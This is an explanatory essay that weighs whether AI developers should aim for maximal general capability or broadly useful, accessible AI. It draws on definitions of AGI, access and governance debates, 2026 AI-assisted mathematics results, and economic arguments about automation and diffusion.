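# Maximal general capability or broadly useful, widely accessible AI: which should developers aim for?

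## The two goals and how they differ

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) pursue the *capability goal*, which is to build the most capable general AI system possible. Others pursue the *broad-use goal*, which is to build AI that is useful for many purposes and available to many people, whether or not it is the most capable. The goals overlap, and a company can hold both, but they conflict when chips and engineers are scarce or when a system seems too dangerous to release to everyone.

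Arguments about which goal to choose combine facts on record, forecasts and value judgments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a definition of its target in 2018, and anyone can check the wording. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, think that AI systems may do a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028, a forecast that events could prove wrong. They also hold that many people should share power over AI, which is a value judgment that no test result can settle.

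### Degrees of capability

*General capability* is how well one system performs across many kinds of task, including ones its developers did not build it for. A chatbot that can translate a letter, correct a computer program and explain a tax form has a good deal of general capability, while even an excellent chess program has almost none.

Researchers can estimate general capability by giving a system many tests and combining the scores, but the meaning of the combined score is open to dispute. Psychologists faced the same problem with people, who tend to do well on other cognitive tests if they do well on one. They named this shared variation *g*. Critics replied that the pattern cannot prove that a single ability causes it, because other causal structures would produce the same scores. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) extends this objection to the search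 for a *g* factor in AI systems. A combined score can still summarize performance on the tasks tested, but it guarantees little about other tasks.

A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached at a given time, so a model stops being one when newer models are well ahead of it. OpenAI's GPT-2 was a frontier language model in 2019, when the company hesitated to release its weights, the trained numbers that determine how a model responds. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls the worry behind that hesitation misplaced in retrospect.

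*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. It became popular in the 2000s among researchers who wanted a contrast with "narrow" AI, which does one kind of thing in one kind of setting. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The two definitions cover different systems. A system that answered every question better than any expert but never acted without a person's instruction could count as generally smarter than humans, yet it would lack the high autonomy that the charter requires.

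Such differences are common, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace them to values. They treat intelligence as a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. Defining AGI requires choosing which abilities count, and that choice expresses a view of what is worth doing. The charter's definition gives priority to work that earns money. So does a test that Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed in 2023, in which a machine has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested that a machine should enter an average American home and make coffee. His test requires a body, whereas a 2023 framework of "levels of AGI" leaves out physical tasks.

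Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find eight dimensions along which definitions diverge:

- whether AGI must perform physical tasks
- whether anyone can measure it in practice
- whether the system's inner processes matter or only its results
- whether the test takes place alone or among other agents
- whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing
- which tasks or benchmarks carry the most weight
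- how much generality the definition demands
- whether it borrows the idea of *g*

Two developers who both say they are building AGI may therefore have different targets. The argument rests on a close reading of published definitions. A developer's choice of which tasks a system should perform depends on values, but whether the system can perform them is a question of fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also doubt that AGI is a worthwhile aim, and they want the people the technology will affect to take part in the decision.

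*Superintelligence* is a more demanding standard. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defines it as an intellect that far outperforms the most gifted people in almost every area, from social skills and general wisdom to creative work in science. He leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. By his definition, companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They achieve things that no individual could, but they are not intellects, and they do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open letter against a rush to build such systems, describes superintelligence similarly, as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

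A *bounded system* is an AI system that its developers deliberately limit in generality, autonomy or capability so that people can keep control of it. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay in favour of building such systems, calls them "Tool AI" and gives three examples. An auction-bidding bot acts on its own but is neither general nor very capable. A small language model is general but weak, and it does not act on its own. AlphaGo is extremely capable at Go but useless for anything else. Systems that combine two of the three properties have more uses and carry more risk, and the essay proposes prohibiting systems that have all three in full. A bounded system can therefore still be powerful, and it can still be dangerous.

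### Four meanings of "accessible"

Broad access is as hard to define as "intelligence". In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) found that AI companies use "democratisation" to mean four different things: wider use of AI, wider participation in developing it, wider distribution of the profits, and wider influence over its governance. For choosing between the two goals, a slightly different set of questions is more useful: whether people can use a system, afford it, modify it, and have a say in how it is governed. Price is separate from use because a system can be simple to operate and still too expensive. Profits matter less here because a person can receive a share of them without ever using a system.

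Whether people use AI depends on ordinary things such as an interface that needs no training and, in some regions, an internet connection. Organisations may also need help fitting AI into their work. *Diffusion*, the spread of a technology into use by people, firms and public bodies, can lag well behind a product's going on sale.

Whether AI is affordable depends on the price of the stronger versions as much as on whether a free one exists. AI companies generally charge for their more powerful tools, as Seger and colleagues observe, so far more people can use some version of a product than can use the best one. Altman argues that widely shared prosperity will require much more AI infrastructure at much lower cost.

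People need more than a subscription to modify a model. Stability AI let anyone download its image generator Stable Diffusion, modify it and build on it, subject to terms of use. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, argued that the Vietnamese know best what suits people in Vietnam. A developer that releases a model with *open weights* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run and modify the model and the developer cannot recall it. Many developers instead keep the model on their own servers, and under *tiered access* they allow different users different capabilities. Permission to modify a model is of little use without the computers to do it, so Seger and colleagues include grants of computing power and smaller models among the ways to widen development. People can also take part earlier, as when more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that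 works in 46 languages.

A say in governance differs from the other kinds of access because people may use it to restrict the others. Seger and colleagues illustrate this with an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from operating the tool, and someone could use it to search for new toxins. This would create a risk of *misuse*, harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. A public that understood this might license a few laboratories to run the tool and insist that everyone have access to the resulting medicines. Many people would then benefit from a system they could not use. Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other forms of democratisation, which have value only when they match the interests and values of the people they affect. Someone who believes that individuals have a right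 to powerful tools, whatever the majority prefers, has reason to reject this claim about legitimacy.

OpenAI's own documents show why the distinctions matter. In its 2018 charter, the company promised to use its influence over AGI "for the benefit of all", which it could do while keeping the system in a few hands. By April 2026, Altman was aiming to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) compares the two texts and also describes Altman's approach as access for everyone. Altman treats a say in governance as a further requirement, since he thinks AI laboratories should not make the key decisions alone. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* notes that he concentrates on users who have access to AGI and does not offer a range of competing providers as an alternative to concentrated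 power. People could therefore have free use of an excellent system without being able to choose who supplies it.

### Two dimensions and four combinations

How capable a system is and how many people have access to it are separate questions. The capability goal concerns only the first, so its supporters could keep the system in one building or give it to the whole world. The broad-use goal requires a system to be useful and widely available, but doesn't specify how capable it must be. Combining high or low capability with wide or narrow access gives four possibilities.

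| | Selected users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Highest general capability** | *A frontier model for selected users:* Meta's LLaMA on its first release in 2023 | *Superintelligence for everyone:* Meta's plan of August 2026 |
| **Limited generality, autonomy or capability** | *Specialised systems under licence:* Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 | *Bounded tools for everyone:* Stable Diffusion |

Meta presented LLaMA, a large language model, as competitive with the best of its day. To prevent misuse, the company gave the weights to academic researchers and others case by case. A week later someone leaked them, and anybody could download the model. A developer can therefore restrict access to a model and still see it become widely available. Google researchers similarly withheld the code for a technique that personalises image generators, but one person reproduced it in 11 days and published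 the result.

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. In November 2024, Google DeepMind began offering the model's weights to academic researchers on request, under terms that forbid commercial use. Stable Diffusion fits its cell less closely, because its limits come from its task of making images, and its developers did not adopt them for the sake of control.

Superintelligence for everyone is so far only an intention. In *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accepts both goals. He says Meta will train leading models and then make them as widely available as it can, with free versions for billions of people. He argues that distributing superintelligence widely will also keep power in balance.

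AI can be widely available without being broadly useful. Biohub, a research organisation founded by Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, has released open models of cells and proteins that anyone may download, but few people other than scientists can do much with them. Developers could serve many purposes with a large collection of narrow tools, or with one general system that handles most requests, so general capability is valuable for broad use too. The disagreement is about how much general capability ordinary purposes require, and what a developer should give up to get more.

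### Where a developer's goal shows itself

Mission statements rarely reveal which goal comes first, because they can easily include both. The OpenAI charter commits the company to broadly distributed benefits and, a few paragraphs later, to staying on the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the ground that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Neither goal explains this promise, and a company that wanted only to own the most capable system would have no reason to make it.

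A developer's targets help show which goal it is pursuing. Altman and Pachocki list three main goals for OpenAI: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. The automated researcher belongs to the capability goal. It could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. OpenAI wants it partly for safety, since Altman and Pachocki believe their researchers will need AI to make fast progress on keeping such systems under human control. The personal AGI belongs to the broad-use goal, though it depends on someone building AGI first. BLOOM's builders instead put their effort into covering 46 languages, which allows more people to use the model even if it does little for its score on the hardest problems.

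How a developer divides its computing power between training new models and serving users shows what it will give up, because a chip can't do both at once. Zuckerberg wants Meta and like-minded companies to devote enough computing power to recursive self-improvement to remain competitive, and "the significant majority" to goals that people choose, but he gives no percentages. Purchases of chips and data centres reveal less than this division does, because the same hardware can be used for either purpose. Altman attributes OpenAI's purchases, which are very large relative to its revenue, to a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder observes that his principles also serve as a rationale for the company's unconventional business moves.

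Developers' product plans also indicate which goal they favor. Altman and Pachocki describe a new phase for OpenAI in which developing frontier capability is only part of the job, and turning it into tools people can use is the larger part. Meta plans a personal agent for everyone, with extra computing power priced by auction for those who want to pay. Zuckerberg says most other laboratories build mainly for companies, governments and other institutions, though his account may be biased because they are his competitors.

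Release decisions are the easiest to check from outside. A developer may publish weights, sell access through its servers, or keep a model for its own staff. It may also stage the release, watching how people use smaller versions before it offers stronger ones. Altman says the GPT-2 episode led OpenAI to a related strategy, *iterative deployment*, which gives society time to adjust to each level of capability. He also expects that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some of its users' freedom for more *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Zuckerberg, who regards open models as a protection against centralised power, promises that Meta will soon resume releasing "some" of them, but he does not commit the company to releasing its most capable models.

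## The case for aiming at the most capable general system

The main argument for the capability goal starts from problems that people have failed to solve. Generations of researchers have worked on cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and a system more able than any of them might make faster progress. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Some valuable problems yield only to a solver above a certain level of ability. Below that threshold, more workers and more time achieve little.
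2. One general system above the threshold can work on all such problems, and building it is easier than building a special system for each.
3. Copying a solution costs very little, so work that the system does once can benefit everyone.

All three steps are claims of fact or forecasts, so evidence can count for or against them.

An early version of this argument appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, since it could make the later ones. His claim depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

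### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, is an early full statement of the argument. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He dislikes the term AGI and uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including directing laboratory equipment, and it can work alone for days or weeks. The hardware used to train it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

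Amodei doesn't expect such a system to transform the world in days. Extra intelligence helps only where intelligence is lacking, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists five other things that can hold progress back: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Even a very intelligent biologist, for example, has to wait for cells to grow.

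Amodei's strongest claims concern biology. He estimates that major discoveries such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing, which come about once a year, drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks these discoveries depend on talent, because the same few researchers often make several of them, frequently in small projects that nobody expected to succeed. Many could also have been made years earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but they took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Since most such discoveries do not depend on one another, many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because many experiments must be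 done in sequence.

The CRISPR example supports the threshold claim less well than it appears to. If biologists had the necessary facts for 25 years, more competent researchers might have found the technique sooner, even if none were cleverer than its discoverers. Powerful AI would bring both greater ability and millions of extra workers, and Amodei doesn't separate the two effects. The distinction matters for choosing a goal, because a developer could supply many competent workers without having the most capable system.

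Amodei presents all this as educated guesswork and expects many details to be wrong. He thinks recursive self-improvement will probably occur but will have a smaller effect than people imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. If he is wrong about that, both the benefits and the dangers could arrive faster than he describes. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks, uses the same definition of powerful AI, so the dangers he fears come from the same kind of system he hopes will cure diseases.

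### Is there a threshold?

Mathematics offers the clearest test, because the work needs no laboratory and experts can usually establish whether an answer is right. In July 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. The best AI system at the time scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

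The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43 problems and is part of an update that corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty questions could have lowered the early scores somewhat, but they probably don't explain most of the rise. The test is useful mainly as a measure of ability. Few people benefit directly from a high score, because the mathematicians who wrote the problems already had the answers.

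Nobody had proved or disproved the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero), which are related to how the prime numbers are spaced. Some zeros are the negative even integers, and Riemann conjectured that all the others are complex numbers with real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to any given size is always close to its expected value.

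In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked an internal research version of Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question about the zeros of the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%, as Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reported. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work. Claude and a third employee also wrote the result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The company said it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

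On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. In NDTV's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI Helped Solve 167-Year-Old Math Puzzle*, he said that he had spent years preparing and guided Claude towards the right approach, and that Claude then made contributions beyond his expertise. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper.

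Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof, as the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its library of known mathematics, checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in one day. They had to rule out a logical error in the code, and also the possibility that it proved an easier statement that merely resembled the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's existing definition, and several separate programs then checked the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the two communities' declaration of 21 November, which certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

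Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, confirmed that all 175,187 modules pass and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The proof also covers a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, though not every wider version. Another team compressed the code to about 76,000 lines and found it correct, as Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*.

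Official recognition will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute awards its $1 million prize only after publication, at least two further years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The prize was still undecided on 4 December, according to Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026). Although there is strong evidence that the proof is correct, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medallist, says no human yet fully understands it.

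Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, said on the day of the announcement that he did not think "any human was about to find this", according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. His judgment favours the threshold claim, although he had not yet seen a manuscript. Anthropic may have improved the model between the failed attempt and the successful one, but an expert had also spent six weeks guiding it. Alpöge's announcement did not identify the version of Claude, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed or whether a weaker model would have succeeded with the same guidance.

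OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem is weaker evidence. The problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, carries another of the Clay Institute's prizes. OpenAI announced its solution in September after an effort that reportedly used 10,000 AI agents and cost $15 million. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University said that OpenAI used the route he and Alpöge had been following with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Some critics also accuse the company of drawing on unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its tools. OpenAI strongly denies wrongdoing. By late November mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it. If Buckmaster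 is right, people with AI assistance were already near a solution, and OpenAI's main contribution may have been computing power.

### One general system or many special ones?

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) includes Lean proofs for many of them, and OpenAI warns that the remaining results could contain errors. One manuscript gives a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, but the proof did not go through the standard procedure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* said in late November that confirming OpenAI's results could take some time. Mathematicians working on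 the same questions will benefit first, and they will also have to do much of the checking.

If most of the manuscripts hold up, they will be good evidence that one system can work on a great many problems within a field. The claim that one system can work on *all* valuable problems needs evidence from other sciences, and 2026 produced less of that. Anthropic said in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). A research group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

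If the Copenhagen researchers are right, Claude joined a human project already under way, and the case is weak evidence of what a general system can discover alone. Their account does offer some support for the finding, which would not rest on Anthropic's word. Biologists may gain a new subject of study, or even a new tool, as they did from the bacterial system behind CRISPR. Benefits for patients would require much more laboratory work.

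The main objection to building one general system is that narrow ones already work so well. Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold won its creators a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, yet it can't write a letter or plan an experiment. Amodei agrees that AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, a related tool that designs proteins, solved important problems far better than people had in decades of physical modelling. A developer could build more such tools without ever building a general system.

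Even if separate narrow models had every skill that AGI promises, they would probably still be unable to handle a problem that nobody foresaw. A collection of 1,000 unconnected skills is no help with a task outside the collection, but a system with only 100 skills might cope if it could extend them to a similar problem, and then use that solution to solve a less similar one. The value of generality therefore depends on how many of these steps a system can take. If it can take only one or two, the large collection may be more useful.

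The claim that a general solver is easier to build is also a claim about cost, and Amodei gives no figures to settle it. Frontier models are very expensive to train and run, while a specialised model can do its one task much more cheaply. The "no free lunch" theorem, which critics sometimes cite as well, is weak evidence against general systems. It shows that no learning method outperforms all others when averaged over every possible problem, but most of those problems have no pattern, while the ones people care about share a good deal of structure.

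Amodei argues that narrow tools, though successful, do only part of a scientist's job. AlphaFold solves a well-defined problem, and it learned to do so from protein structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment. Most of biology lacks data of that quality. Amodei therefore imagines a "virtual biologist" that would choose the questions, invent new ways of measuring, and tell people or laboratory robots which experiments to run. It would use narrow tools and could write new ones.

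The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed this pattern. A general model did much of the mathematics, but people could trust the result within a day only because of Lean and the other checkers, which are narrow programs that do a single task reliably. The example shows that the two kinds of system work well together, but not that the general one must be as capable as possible. A somewhat weaker model might direct the same tools well enough for most purposes.

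Direct comparisons of specialised and general systems are scarce, but Google DeepMind has tried both on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. In 2024 two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four problems, according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general model, solved five. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) reports that it worked from the ordinary text of the problems, within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours.

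The general model did better, but the comparison wasn't controlled. The problems were different, and the field had advanced for a year. Google DeepMind had also given Gemini extra mathematical training and a collection of good solutions to consult, so it was partly specialized. Success in a mathematics contest also doesn't indicate whether a general model could replace AlphaFold.

### From a solution to a benefit

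A proof is easy to copy, and dozens of people recompiled Alpöge's files within two days. Understanding spreads more slowly, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted a guide to the methods for other mathematicians. The proof immediately confirms hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis was true. Yates doubts that it will change many people's lives, but he adds that knowledge of fundamental structures has often turned out to be useful in unexpected ways.

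People can receive a solution without access to the system that found it, as with the drug-discovery tool that Seger and colleagues describe. The Riemann proof, the Navier–Stokes claim and the 722 manuscripts all came from models that their developers had not released. After OpenAI's September announcement, *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (European Mathematical Society, 2026) raised open access to research tools as a concern, along with authorship and credit. A supporter of the capability goal can reply that a cure is worth having whoever owns the system that found it. But the owner decides which problems the system works on, and solving a famous mathematical problem may bring a company more prestige than curing a disease of poor countries.

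Medical advances are harder to spread than mathematical ones because someone must test each new drug, manufacture it and get it to patients. Amodei thinks that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that very effective ones would pass faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. A malaria vaccine that works after one dose would also be much easier to distribute than a treatment that patients need every time they catch the disease.

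Amodei is less confident that the benefits of powerful AI will spread than that it will make the discoveries. Average output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about $75,000 in the United States, and some people will refuse treatments that work. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years, and only with a huge effort from governments, charities and the AI companies themselves.

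## The case for aiming at broad usefulness

Amodei's doubts about the poorest countries point to a weakness in the capability goal, because a system can solve a problem without most people benefiting. Some supporters of the broad-use goal also argue that AGI is too vague a target to guide research. Others want AI that extends what people can do instead of replacing them, or believe that most of a technology's benefit comes from its widespread use. These arguments are independent, so a researcher might consider AGI a hopeless target and have no opinion about who should have access to AI.

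### AGI as a target for research

Disagreement about what AGI means also affects the quality of research, according to Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- *Illusion of consensus:* people who use the same word assume that they share a goal.
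- *Supercharging bad science:* vague goals encourage claims that nobody can test. For example, some researchers credited a model with "imagination" because it could link objects to their wider visual context.
- *Presuming value-neutrality:* researchers present a goal as purely technical when it also depends on political, social or ethical choices.
- *Goal lottery:* luck or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal with too little merit. Top benchmark scores bring researchers money and prestige, even when they are a poor guide to performance in real use.
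- *Generality debt:* developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from "technical debt", the extra work that programmers store up by taking shortcuts.
- *Normalized exclusion:* the people who set the goals leave out affected communities and other disciplines. The cost of computing power also excludes most universities.

OpenAI's target illustrates several of these problems. Its charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, but according to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a profit target will lead to the most useful products, particularly for minorities.

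They make three recommendations. Researchers should state specific goals, so that others can judge whether the goals are worthwhile and have been met. The field should pursue many goals by many methods, and divide its computing power more evenly among them. It should also include more people in choosing the goals, such as users, experts from other fields and the workers who label data. The history of AI offers some support for variety. Researchers neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which proved disappointing.

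Someone could accept all six criticisms and still keep AGI as the goal if researchers defined it better. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they cannot rule this out, and they credit the 2023 "levels of AGI" framework with avoiding some of the traps. They give three reasons to abandon the goal anyway. People like AGI because it offers a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The words "general" and "intelligence" also attract exaggerated hopes and fears, however carefully researchers define them. And if the field needs one overarching goal, it should be to support and benefit human beings.

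That alternative is at least as vague as AGI, and people who disagree about what benefits human beings could easily fall into the same illusion of consensus. The argument is also weaker against a developer who pursues general capability by aiming for specific test results, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which a general model reached in 2025. Most of the paper's evidence is examples of poor research practice, many of which occur outside work on AGI, so it is hard to tell how much harm the goal itself does.

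### Replacing people or extending their abilities

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson (2022) argues in *The Turing Trap* that imitating humans became a goal for much of AI research, with bad economic effects. He distinguishes *automation*, in which machines do what people already do, from *augmentation*, in which machines help people do what they could not do before. Both can raise productivity, but workers have more bargaining power under augmentation because employers still need them to use the machines, whereas employers can often dismiss workers whose work is automated.

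Workers can ask for higher pay and a say in decisions partly because an employer cannot own the knowledge in their heads. Once that knowledge is in software, a company can own, copy and concentrate it. A government could still share the gains with people whose labour nobody needed, but they would have little power to object if the government stopped. This situation, in which people without power have no way to improve their position, is called the "Turing Trap".

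Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation produces less wealth. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, people would have had unlimited clay pots and plenty of leisure, but no modern medicine. Similarly, Amazon could have put robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops and saved a little money. It created more value by offering a far larger selection, customer reviews and shopping at any hour.

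Three groups nevertheless have reasons to prefer automation. Engineers like to copy human abilities because they already know the task is possible. Managers can cut their largest cost by automating one task at a time, without redesigning the business. Governments often tax labour more heavily than capital. In the United States in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson wants to remove these excess incentives but doesn't propose slowing technology down.

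He argues against imitation more than against capability. AlphaFold does something no human can do, and biologists use it to do more. However, the most capable *general* system could presumably do ordinary human jobs as well as work no human can do, so its developer could not prevent automation just by intending the system to augment workers.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, use a stricter test. A technology is "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They divide technologies into five types:

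- *Labour-augmenting* technologies make workers faster at their existing tasks.
- *Capital-augmenting* technologies improve existing machines.
- *Automating* technologies take over workers' tasks.
- *Expertise-levelling* technologies let less expert workers do what once required an expert.
- *New task-creating* technologies produce work that demands new expertise.

Only the creation of new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

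Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the differences with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides an untrained person through every repair, which cuts the airline's costs and the mechanics' pay. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets beginners compete with senior mechanics. A third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no workers to displace. A real tool from Schneider Electric, which suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports, reportedly halved the time engineers spend on the reports, but no data exist on whether it raised anyone's wages.

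They think such tools are uncommon mainly because companies expect to earn more from automation and because the AI community has an "ideological vision" in which AGI is the highest pursuit. If they are right, a developer that wants to help workers must choose to do so deliberately, since market incentives and the research culture favor other goals.

Critics question whether developers can apply these distinctions. Gans, in *wtf is pro worker ai*, shares the hope for more equal outcomes but doubts that anyone knows what "pro-worker AI" means. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls the line between automation and augmentation vague and "empirically undertested", and recommends questioning the economic system that concentrates the gains from automation. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves say that most real technologies combine several types.

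The goals of making AI pro-worker and making it broadly useful can also conflict. Ride-hailing apps made a driver's knowledge of the streets much less valuable. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60%, while their earnings fell relative to the average. Passengers and new drivers gained, but existing drivers lost. An AI tool that let anyone do skilled work without training would be extremely broadly useful, yet it would fail the pro-worker test. Deciding which goal matters more is a value judgment.

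### From invention to everyday use

The argument from diffusion concerns how quickly people put a technology to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call "normal" despite their enormous effects. They present their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it, so someone can accept the description and reject the prediction.

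Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divides the process into four stages. Each has its own measure of progress and its own causes of delay:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | An AI code editor | Studies comparing people with and without the product | Unreliable performance and the last details of a working product |
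| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Time to learn, and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A model can pass the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work requires a product that reliably finds the right cases and does not invent any. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and their firms may have to change how they train staff and charge clients. Factory owners who adopted electricity likewise had to change their organisations as well as their equipment.

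Adoption also affects invention. Narayanan argues that developers have already used most of what models can learn from the internet, so further progress depends on learning from practice. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. If so, a developer that neglected users would lose information it needed to build better systems. Another consequence, according to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, is that buying more chips cannot speed up changes that depend on people and institutions.

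Narayanan cites radiology as an example of a mistaken prediction. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Employment projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't attribute the growth to any particular task that radiologists do better than AI.

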